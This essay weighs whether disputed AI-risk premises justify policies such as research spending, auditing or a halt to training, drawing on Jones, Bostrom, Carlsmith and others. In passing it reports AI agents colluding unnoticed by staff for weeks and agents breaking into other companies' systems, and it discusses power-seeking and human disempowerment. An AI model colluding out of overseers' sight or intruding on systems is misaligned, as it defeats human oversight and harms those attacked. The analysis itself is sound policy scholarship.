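The economist Charles Jones makes such an argument in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year was worthwhile in most of the cases he modelled, even with no value placed on future generations. The exceptions were mainly cases where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. His model needs a probability that AI kills everyone, but it doesn't depend on how that happens. Part of the risk could come from people using AI to design a virus, so some of the case for spending also survives without the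 premise that AI will seek power.

Spending is much easier to justify by the interests of living people than a permanent ban is. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a superintelligence that went well would let medicine hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it now is better for them than never building it as long as

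(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be about 33%.

The premise that superintelligence would cure ageing is at least as contested as anything in the case for a ban. The comparison is also between building it immediately and never building it. When Bostrom allows for delay, he often finds it best to wait some years for safety research if the initial risk is high. Counting future generations would change this result a great deal, because if billions of people in later centuries matter as much as we do, even a very long delay does little harm compared with extinction. An advocate of a permanent ban therefore has to rely on the interests of future generations more than an advocate of research funding or a short pause does.

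Shulman and Thornley argue that governments would lose little safety by ignoring the longtermist premise, because measures against catastrophe partly duplicate one another. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. A measure that halves either probability removes half a percentage point of risk, but a second measure that halves the other removes only a further quarter of a point. This is a good argument against ever larger budgets, but it is less convincing against a halt to AI development, because if AI is as dangerous as the most worried experts believe, a halt might remove most of the risk that research and testing would leave.

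### What two rival views agreed on

The removal test relies on the analyst to judge honestly whether the other grounds for the demand are good enough. The analyst can check that judgement with the two-view test, by asking whether people with rival views of AI's future would both accept the demand.

Two influential and very different accounts of AI's future appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon transforms the world. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Members of both teams spent two days at a workshop that July looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and found none. They then wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal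 Technology* with Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who had brought the group together. Asterisk published it in November 2025.

They agreed on a substantial list of policies:

- Developers of the most advanced AI should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should evaluate systems regularly during training and at the end of it.
- Whistleblowers and independent researchers need better legal protection.
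- Governments should build enough expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
- Current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- Governments should watch for rapid gains in AI capability that a company keeps secret.

Both teams agreed that AI systems will continue to be misaligned on the current trajectory, often in ways that tests don't detect, and that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned. Kapoor and his co-author think other means of control can keep misalignment manageable. The *AI 2027* team agrees about weaker systems, but expects those means to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. The teams also disagree about recursive self-improvement, which Kapoor and his co-author expect to run into limits outside the laboratory, such as the need for real-world data.

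Of the three demands in the table, incident reporting passes easily, since both teams want the public to learn about safety incidents quickly. Independent testing passes as a general idea, but the article doesn't say whether a bad result should stop a release, and an auditor who can only publish a report has much less power than one who can block a product. A halt to training is not among the points of agreement.

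Narayanan and colleagues found the same problem in the proposals they compared. California's SB 1047 and an academic paper on frontier AI regulation both start from the risk of catastrophe, but the paper proposes licensing and the bill doesn't. An analyst can avoid mistaking a shared heading for a shared policy by showing each side a specific clause and asking who would choose the auditor, what the auditor could see, and what would happen if the model failed.

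Two sides can also support the same rule for different lengths of time. The *AI 2027* team thinks it may eventually make sense to hand important decisions to AI, once someone has rigorously shown that it is aligned or adequately controlled. Kapoor and his co-author expect controlling AI to remain one of the main things people do. Both can support a rule keeping AI out of critical systems today and disagree in ten years about whether to repeal it.

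Some of the forecasts that both teams share in the article now look wrong. They expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. The Decoder reported that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. In November three computer scientists published a faster algorithm for a decades-old problem and wrote that its main ideas came entirely from an AI model. Both teams also expected AI to remain mostly a tool, unable to work by itself for long periods, until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people do at least as well, but faster and more cheaply. The OpenAI agents whose collusion staff missed for weeks don't fit that forecast well.

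None of the agreed policies needed these forecasts as premises. The case for auditing is that outsiders can't otherwise tell how safe a system is, and this is at least as true of a system that does original mathematics. The case for the rule about critical systems is that nobody can yet show that an AI system is reliable and aligned, and a system that can produce a brilliant proof can still wipe a database.

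The forecasts mattered more for how long the agreed measures would be enough. Both teams thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* team agreed only barely, with median dates from 2030 to 2035. Both accepted that if it did arrive soon, AI would no longer be a normal technology. If progress continues to be faster than they expected, the *AI 2027* team will presumably want stricter measures sooner. Kapoor and his co-author have said that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed or was no longer useful. So the two teams could still agree that auditing is worthwhile while disagreeing about whether it is anywhere near enough.

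The failed forecasts also show a limit of the method, since agreement between two rival groups provides no protection against a mistake they share. The article also leaves out some views that influence legislatures, such as the belief that any binding rule would give China the lead in AI.

### RAND's search for common ground

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, which the research institute RAND published in March, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) looked for agreement about aims instead of policies. They argue that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI. The first is a way of living with AI in which people keep meaningful agency, roughly the ability to set their own goals and pursue them. The second is enough stability between rival powers to make building such an arrangement possible. Yuan (2026), who introduces the paper to Chinese readers under the same title, highlights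 its claim that neither the United States nor China wants to lose the ability to decide its own future.

This aim doesn't depend on power-seeking AI. Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author of the paper, explains in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that people could lose their agency gradually and experience the loss as a convenience. Decisions would get easier until AI had shaped all the options people chose between. In the removal test, this concern can be tried as another ground for a demand. It would support limits on how governments and companies use AI to guide people's choices, but it gives less support to a halt to training, since existing models can already guide choices this way.

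The shared aim, however, is too general to test specific demands. In pursuit of the same aim, Miotti could say that only a treaty against superintelligence would preserve human agency, and an American who wants to win the race could say that only an American victory would. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported similar agreement at a meeting of experts. Their estimates of when AGI would arrive varied widely, but several thought that the shortening of expert forecasts strengthened the case for early, precautionary planning. Few people oppose planning, so it is hard to infer which plan these experts would accept.

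### Testing policies against five scenarios

Two views can't cover everything that might happen. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used five scenarios to choose policies for Europe:

- In *Plateau*, AI progress slows and the technology spreads widely.
- In *Big AI*, progress continues at its current pace and a few companies dominate.
- In *Arms Race*, the United States and China compete at the expense of safety.
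- In *Diplomacy*, a serious incident or credible evidence of catastrophic risk leads governments to negotiate safety standards and perhaps pauses.
- In *Takeoff*, AI fully automates its own research and development.

CFG's *AI Preparedness* started with more than forty policies. Seven CFG staff members independently scored each one from 1 to 3 for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty of implementation. They also judged how each policy would perform in each scenario and whether it could do harm in any of them. Finally, they stated how confident they were in recommending each policy and picked their ten favourites. CFG kept twenty policies that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to those that staff recommended with high confidence and often placed in their top ten.

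CFG flagged a policy as potentially controversial if three or more evaluators saw a serious downside in particular scenarios or thought the policy's value depended heavily on which scenario came about. A flag didn't remove the policy from the list. The rule is sensible because a policy that helps a little in four scenarios and does great harm in a fifth may still have a respectable average score, and a legislator would want to know about the harm.

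CFG describes how each policy does in each scenario, which is more useful than a total across scenarios. For example, it considers partnerships with countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea essential in *Arms Race*, because they would keep a superpower from isolating any one country. It sees only moderate value in them in *Takeoff*, because AI would advance faster than diplomats could coordinate.

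The scores are fairly weak evidence. All seven evaluators worked for the organisation that wrote the scenarios, and CFG says readers should treat the scores as indicative. The report's summary and conclusion also list different policies as the six most urgent. The summary includes hiring AI experts into government and research on making models harder to misuse, while the conclusion replaces these with simpler digital regulation and semiconductors. CFG warns that its twenty policies work as a system and that governments shouldn't adopt only some of them, but it admits that its method doesn't capture how the policies affect one another. A policy that looks robust by itself may therefore be of little use if governments reject the others.

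The choice of scenarios can determine the result before anyone scores a policy. As CFG summarises them, none of the five scenarios ends with AI disempowering humanity. *Takeoff* comes closest, since people struggle to oversee systems they no longer understand, but living conditions improve dramatically. A halt to training would look like a serious mistake in most of these futures. If CFG added a scenario in which an uncontrollable system destroyed civilisation, the halt might be the only policy that did well, and many of the twenty would be nearly useless.

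Splitting a scenario can have a similar effect. If an analyst replaced *Plateau* with three versions of slow progress, a halt would fail in two more scenarios, even without new evidence about how likely slow progress is. It therefore makes sense to ask both a policy's opponents and its supporters to contribute a scenario each, and not to treat the number of scenarios a policy passes as the probability that it will work.

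The measure of success also matters. CFG judged policies by what they contributed to Europe's position, so a policy that made the whole world safer but put European companies at a disadvantage could rate poorly.

### Why easy measures do well

A policy passes these tests if nobody has a strong reason to reject it, so the tests favour measures that impose little on anyone. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue for "win-win" policies that would reduce risk without meaningfully affecting innovation, and against overregulating in the short term. Governments should adopt any such policies that exist, but considering only these excludes every policy that requires giving something up.

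CFG's list of twenty policies includes some that are expensive or difficult, such as a research institution for AI modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and a unified European capital market, which it rates as hard to achieve politically. But these mostly build something or remove an obstacle. CFG says it preferred robust and feasible policies to ones that suit a single scenario or face strong political opposition. A halt to training has both drawbacks, and nothing like it is on the list. The closest proposal is to develop ways of verifying international agreements, for instance by tracking hardware, which would make a later halt easier to enforce without committing anyone to it.

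This bias does little harm when a legislator only wants to know what can pass now. It is more serious when someone cites the tests as evidence that mild measures are enough, because a measure can be useful whether or not the contested premise is true and still be inadequate if it is true. For each demand, one should therefore also ask how much danger it would remove if the premise were true. Incident reporting, for example, does best in the removal test and the two-view test, but if a system could take permanent control, the report might arrive too late for anyone to act on it.

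## Putting numbers on a disputed premise

When a demand fails the removal test, as an indefinite halt to training does, the analyst needs an estimate of the harm's probability. The analyst also needs the break-even probability, above which the policy's expected benefit exceeds its cost.

### From six premises to one probability

Each of Carlsmith's six probabilities assumes that the earlier steps hold, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six hold by 2070. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same questions to superforecasters, in a project that Carlsmith's employer paid for. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) reports their answers. Each running product in the table is the figure in its row multiplied by all the figures above it.

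| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Running product | Superforecasters, 2023 | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Suppose someone accepts all of Carlsmith's figures except the one for alignment difficulty. If they think safe systems will be nearly as easy to build as dangerous ones, they might lower that figure to 10%, and the overall estimate falls from about 5% to about 1.3%. If they raise it to 80%, the estimate is about 10%. In practice the other figures would probably change too, because someone who expects alignment to be very hard is also likely to expect more failures after release.

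The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps, including alignment difficulty, but much less worried about what would happen once dangerous systems were in use. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that power-seeking which had already done a trillion dollars of damage would go on to permanently disempower nearly everyone, while the superforecasters gave 5%. Replacing his 40% with their 5% lowers his overall estimate to about 0.6%. Better evidence that alignment is hard would therefore do little to settle this disagreement, and evidence about whether people can contain such damage would do more.

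Carlsmith doesn't think the disempowerment step is obvious either. A trillion dollars in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and far less severe than humans losing control. But he thinks a world that had let things get that bad might well fail to recover.

The two columns also differ on the last step, which is a value judgement. Carlsmith is less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. Legislators who would find permanent disempowerment unacceptable can set this step to 100%, which raises the product of the superforecasters' estimates to about 0.5%.

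### Whether multiplying many steps biases the result

Carlsmith's original overall estimate ranged from about 1% to 40% when he entered low and high estimates for the steps, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Some critics argue that multiplying the probabilities of many steps makes the final estimate too low. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so each extra step lowers the total. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, while splitting the same story into twelve steps at 90% each gives 28%. People also struggle to fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true, so they may assign the later ones too low a probability. And the product covers only one route to disaster. Someone might, for example, build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.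 Carlsmith accepts this last objection and would add a percentage point or two for it.

The superforecasters' answers fit the objection. Overall, they put the probability that all six premises hold at 1%, about five times the product of their estimates for the separate steps. Part of the gap could come from the arithmetic, since the product of a group's medians isn't necessarily the median of its members' products.

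*Eli’s review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* makes the related complaint that the argument lists what has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, when it could instead list what has to go right for the world to become safe. If safety required five separate successes, each with a 90% chance, the chance of all five would be 59%, leaving a 41% chance of failure. Under this framing, the same reluctance to use extreme probabilities pushes the estimate of risk up.

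Carlsmith replies that stating a claim in one piece can hide how many things it requires. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak confirmation because he already knew the longer version's result. A more useful check is for an analyst to estimate the conclusion both directly and step by step, preferably with different people making each estimate, and to investigate any large difference.

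### The break-even probability

Suppose a harm has probability p if the government does nothing new, and would cause a loss L. A policy costs C and removes a share r of the risk. If r is 10%, for example, the policy reduces a 3% risk to 2.7%. Its expected benefit is p × r × L, which exceeds the cost when p is greater than

C / (r × L)

This is the break-even probability. Calculating it doesn't require anyone to know how likely the harm is.

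These figures are only an illustration. The harm is the death of everyone in the United States, about 340 million people. At $10 million per life, roughly the value American agencies use, the loss is $3.4 quadrillion. Two policies would each remove 10% of the risk. One costs $340 billion, or $1,000 per American, and the other costs $6.8 trillion, or $20,000 per American.

- Cheap policy: $340 billion / (10% × $3.4 quadrillion) = 0.1%
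- Costly policy: $6.8 trillion / (10% × $3.4 quadrillion) = 2%

The cost of a policy has to include whatever people give up because of it. For a research programme this may be little more than the budget, but for a halt to AI development it would include any medicines and income that arrived later or not at all.

Multiplying a risk by the value of a life also becomes less reliable as a policy gets more expensive. Agencies derive that value from what people will pay to avoid very small risks. For larger risks, the calculated amount can exceed what people have to spend. Jones points out that, at $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

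### Comparing the break-even with published forecasts

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. These figures appear in Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The cheap policy passes with either median, but the costly one passes only with the experts'.

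The experts' result for the costly policy depends on the illustration treating the cost and the loss as simultaneous. If the disaster would come in 40 years and the government discounts future losses at 2% a year (the lower of the rates that Shulman and Thornley report the Environmental Protection Agency using), the break-even probabilities rise to about 0.22% for the cheap policy and 4.4% for the costly one. The cheap policy still passes on both medians, but the costly one no longer passes on either.

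The medians also don't show how widely each group disagreed internally. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less, and a quarter gave 12% or more. A quarter of the superforecasters gave close to zero, and a quarter gave 1% or more. Recruitment may explain some of the difference between the groups. A comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes the tournament's report as saying that 42% of the experts across all subjects had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement were already worried about AI.

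How someone asks the question can matter even more. According to the same discussion, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when asked for percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the organisers, but that it was probably smaller among tournament participants, who had more experience with probabilities or had already thought about the subject. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could change which policies pass.

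Surveys of AI researchers give higher figures. One, published in 2024 by Katja Grace and colleagues, had more than 2,500 respondents who had written for leading AI outlets. Jones reports that their median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The costly policy would pass at either figure. However, Narayanan and Kapoor note criticism that the people who chose to respond may have differed from those who didn't.

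*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer source, a panel of 339 experts who make forecasts every month. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the risk that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within a five-year period. The median estimate for the period to 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

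In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture in May was already more than an assistant, so the slow scenario's figure is probably too low to rely on alone. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that both groups in the 2022 tournament had underestimated AI progress. If faster progress brings more risk, as the panel thinks, this underestimate is a reason to expect the tournament's extinction estimates to be somewhat low too.

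The panel's 10% is the probability of a smaller disaster than the 2% break-even assumes, so the two should not be compared directly. If exactly a tenth of Americans died, the loss would be $340 trillion, and the break-even probability would be 1% for the cheap policy and 20% for the costly one. The cheap policy would then be worth its cost under both slow and rapid progress, and the costly one under neither. But a catastrophe that meets the panel's definition could also kill everyone. The costly policy breaks even at a 10% probability if such a catastrophe would kill 20% of Americans on average, and at a 2% probability only if it would kill all of them. An argument for a policy should use a probability and a loss that refer to the same event and period.

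### The policy's effect is a disputed premise too

The calculation so far assumes that both policies remove 10% of the risk. Nobody has measured that share for any real policy aimed at preventing extinction, and it affects the result exactly as much as the value of the loss does. If the policies remove only 1% of the risk, the break-even probabilities rise tenfold, to 1% and 20%. The table ignores discounting.

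| Estimate of the risk | $340 billion, removes 10% | $6.8 trillion, removes 10% | $340 billion, removes 1% | $6.8 trillion, removes 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (median superforecaster, 2022) | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 3% (median AI expert, 2022) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 5% (lower median in Grace's survey) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Two people can therefore agree about the danger and still disagree about the policy. One might accept the experts' 3% but doubt that a national halt would achieve much if developers moved abroad. The other might think the halt would make things worse, for instance by giving less careful developers the lead. The share of the risk removed would then be negative, and no probability of disaster would be high enough to justify the policy.

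It can help to calculate how much a policy would have to achieve to justify its cost. On Shulman and Thornley's assumptions, their $400 billion programme is worth its cost if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by about 0.06 percentage points. They claim it would lower the risk by at least 0.1 points and think 0.5 is a better estimate. A sceptic has to explain why the reduction would be smaller than 0.06 points, but doesn't have to settle on a rival figure.

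The formula also uses the risk without the policy, while published forecasts usually include whatever the forecaster expects governments to do. Some members of the 2026 panel, for example, thought that early disasters would prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, so their low estimates aren't evidence that such rules are unnecessary. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay draws a comparison with asteroids. If people were certain to deflect any large asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection. The commenter adds that AI has no clear baseline without intervention, because companies already try to make their products controllable for commercial reasons.

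### Jones's estimates of how much to spend

The break-even formula applies to a policy with a known cost. Jones instead asks how much a country should spend each year when each extra dollar reduces risk less than the one before and lowers living standards more.

In Jones's baseline case, there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone after ten years. Spending a full year's GDP would lower that risk to 0.75%, and no amount of spending could lower it below 0.5%. If a life is valued at $10 million and future generations are given no weight, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

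| Change from the baseline | Best annual spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The initial risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP would remove 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
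| One future generation, as large as the present population, counts too | 29.5% |

More effective spending doesn't always justify a larger budget. At 80%, the best share is lower than in the baseline because less money removes most of the removable risk.

Spending can also fall to zero. Jones calculates what the removable risk is worth to an average person. In the baseline, a life saved ten years from now is worth roughly 120 years of income today. Multiplying this by the 1% risk, and by the half of that risk that spending could remove, gives 0.6 years of income. He then multiplies by the ten years available for spending and by the effectiveness of 50%, which gives 3. When this figure is below about 1, even the first dollar isn't worth spending. If the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the figure is 0.3, so the country should spend nothing.

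To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran ten million simulations with different values for the main assumptions. When the initial risk was equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 2%, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he raised the upper limit on the risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs with no spending fell to 13%.

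These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so the one-third share of runs with no spending isn't the probability that spending would be wasted. The figures for effectiveness are the weakest, because no country has tried spending even 1% of GDP on AI safety (more than $310 billion a year for the United States), and it isn't clear that there are enough good projects or qualified people. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give an exact figure but that the right one was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The model supports that general conclusion much better than it supports the specific figure of 15.8%.

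It also doesn't show whether anyone should stop building AI, since it assumes development continues. In a related 2024 analysis, Jones weighed faster economic growth against a one-time risk of extinction and found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also made people live longer.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not use estimates of extinction risk from AI. They point out that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take the number seriously without evidence. In their view, a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and a forecaster's hunch doesn't meet that standard. They consider three ways to derive a probability and reject each for AI extinction risk.

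The first is induction from similar past events. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the records of other drivers, and the estimate changes only modestly with the choice of records. Forecasters of AI risk have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligence or lose control of it. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems are closer comparisons, but nobody knows how to estimate the probability of extinction from the frequency of such incidents.

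Scientists have such a method for asteroids. It combines induction with the second approach, deduction from a reliable model. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones because the relationship between size and frequency is physical. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is no equivalent theory for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but even a correct estimate would leave open whether people could control such an AI. Carlsmith's calculation combines six judgements, so although it looks deductive, it isn't derived from a reliable model.

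That leaves subjective probability, which relies on the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record, though a common reason to trust a forecaster, can't show who is good at estimating very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. The second forecaster exaggerates some risks ten-thousandfold, but those cases are so rare, and the penalty for each is so small, that their scores look almost the same. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart with one standard scoring rule, and around a trillion with another.

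They also think the published estimates are probably too high, partly because of who takes up AI research and forecasting. Even a correct estimate may not convey much. While chairing the Federal Trade Commission, Lina Khan described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of disaster at only 15%.

This is a strong case against treating 3% as a measurement, or preferring it to 0.38% on the grounds that experts produced it. The sceptics and worried experts who spent eight weeks arguing in 2023 hardly changed their minds, which also suggests there is little evidence to base a precise figure on. But this doesn't mean a government can avoid the question.

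Carlsmith observes that people often bet on the future through their actions, even when they make no forecast. A government might accept that the cheap policy would remove 10% of the risk and that lives are worth $10 million each, but reject the policy as too expensive. It would then be acting as if the risk were below 0.1%, and stating that figure would at least let others challenge it.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a government may reject a policy for lack of proof, as a jury can acquit someone without believing they are innocent. That is reasonable for policies that restrict what people may do, which are their main concern. It is less convincing for research funding, since governments often pay for research without knowing whether it will be useful. Uncertainty also weakens their own claims that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential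 risk. As another reader points out in a comment beneath the essay, it is hard to be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk.

A rough range can settle some questions. Shulman and Thornley say that their estimates don't have to be accurate, because it is often enough for the risk to exceed some low value. In the original illustration, the cheap policy is worth its cost at every point between 0.25% and 12%, the range that contains the middle half of the AI experts' answers. Anyone who accepts that range can support the policy without choosing a number. The costly policy breaks even at 2%, inside the range, so the decision on that policy depends on the number chosen, and the unreliability of the estimates is a serious problem.

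Some policies can be compared without estimating the probability of disaster. If two policies each remove 10% of the same risk and differ only in price, the cheaper one is better however likely the disaster is. If they remove different shares of the risk, a government with a fixed budget can compare the cost of each percentage point removed. This ranking still requires estimates of how effective each policy is, and it doesn't show whether the best one is worth buying. It may not be if the risk is close to zero, as the lowest quarter of superforecasters believe.

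Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should choose policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and helpful even if the risk is negligible. The reader who questioned their confidence agreed, but asked whether governments should also make sure the policies help if the risk is high.

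## Choosing a policy when the premise stays disputed

Some demands fail the removal test and have a break-even probability within the range of serious estimates. An indefinite halt to training large AI models is probably one of them. A legislature can't wait for the dispute to end, since leaving the law unchanged also has consequences. It needs a way to decide without knowing who is right about the premise.

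### Avoiding the worst outcome

Maximin means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a farmer can plant wheat, which earns $100,000 in a normal year and nothing in a drought, or millet, which earns $40,000 in a normal year and $30,000 in a drought. A farmer who follows maximin plants millet, no matter how rare droughts are.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) recommends this approach when a new technology brings a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify. He was answering Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. He notes that governments already act on rough estimates of the risks from pandemics, climate change and genetic modification, and argues that estimates of AI risk shouldn't have to meet a stricter standard.

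The condition that the risk be nontrivial is important, because without it the farmer would plant millet even where a drought came once in a thousand years. Tokson thinks AI meets the condition because, he says, most experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. The survey by Grace and colleagues supports this only for some wordings of the question. Some sceptics would deny that AI meets the condition. In Mounk's interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Kaplan compares the danger to aliens landing tomorrow. People can use maximin without agreeing on a probability, but they have to agree that it isn't negligible.

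Tokson defends rules like California's SB 1047, not a ban. He also accepts that regulation could be a mistake if the innovation lost seemed likely to outweigh the harm prevented. That is sensible, but someone who applied maximin strictly wouldn't weigh likely benefits. In effect, Tokson treats precaution as a presumption that good evidence of benefits could overturn.

A ban also has worst cases. Besides the familiar point that authoritarian states would keep developing AI, Winter and Bullock argue that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. If extinction is possible with or without a ban, maximin produces a tie. Supporters of a ban could reply that an AI takeover is much more likely than a pandemic that only AI could have stopped, but then they are relying on probabilities again.

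This objection has little force against a rule like SB 1047. Such a rule might delay a few large developers or give the public false confidence, but it is hard to see how either could lead to extinction. Maximin therefore gives reasonable support to moderate rules that reduce a catastrophic risk, but it helps little in deciding whether to impose a ban.

The European Union endorses a milder kind of precaution, in which officials compare the drawbacks of regulating with those of not regulating. Winter and Bullock find this more reasonable than a strict rule against anything not yet proved safe. They start from the observation that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run, but admit that this is almost as rough a guide as the strict rule. It is least useful in this dispute, because people who fear misaligned AI think AI will be an exception.

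### Resilience and the view of AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue instead for resilience, the capacity to deal with harm when it comes. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could reveal whether it is. Early in 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. The risk of nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because more observations probably won't show whether a war will happen.

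They think the risk may be zero mainly because of how organisations adopt technology. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with an important decision. They regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem, and expect AI to help people detect it.

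Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the newsletter version of their essay "AI as Normal Technology" that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They mainly mean "nonproliferation", which limits who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or bans on open-weight models that anyone can download. Such limits leave fewer companies in the market. If many applications then rely on one model, a single flaw in it exposes them all, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread in the 2000s. Fewer researchers would also have enough access to study the most advanced models.

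They sort measures for resilience into four groups:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press
- building knowledge and capacity, through research funding, transparency rules and technical expertise in government
- preparing for specific harms, with early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers
- spreading AI widely, through competition, open models and a variety of regulators

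Narayanan and Kapoor expect all but one of their proposals to help no matter what AI turns out to be like. The exception is spreading AI widely, which they accept could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend it, but cautiously and while staying ready to change course. This is the weakest part of their programme, because a government can stop encouraging open models but can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

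They returned to the subject in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the writer Derek Thompson. They give three signs that an intervention is extraordinary and needs a stronger justification: it restricts activity before any harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through emergency powers.

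These criteria suit misuse better than misalignment. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, one can argue that the developer isn't directly responsible, but if a model attacks a company by itself during a test, the developer is the obvious party to restrict. The ban that Sanders and Casar propose is precautionary, but it restricts the companies that build the systems, and Congress would have to pass it in the usual way. The principle that restrictions on freedom need a justification people could reasonably accept is a better objection to the ban, though Tokson replies that taking this principle seriously would invalidate many existing laws.

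In their May essay, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks, and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. But they estimate that the best open models are only months behind the leading closed ones, so restrictions mainly allow time to improve defences. They also admit that the US government is bad at resilience, because resilience requires many agencies, legislators and companies to work together, while a president acting alone can restrict AI companies. This makes their programme less attractive, because a cruder policy may be better if the government can carry it out.

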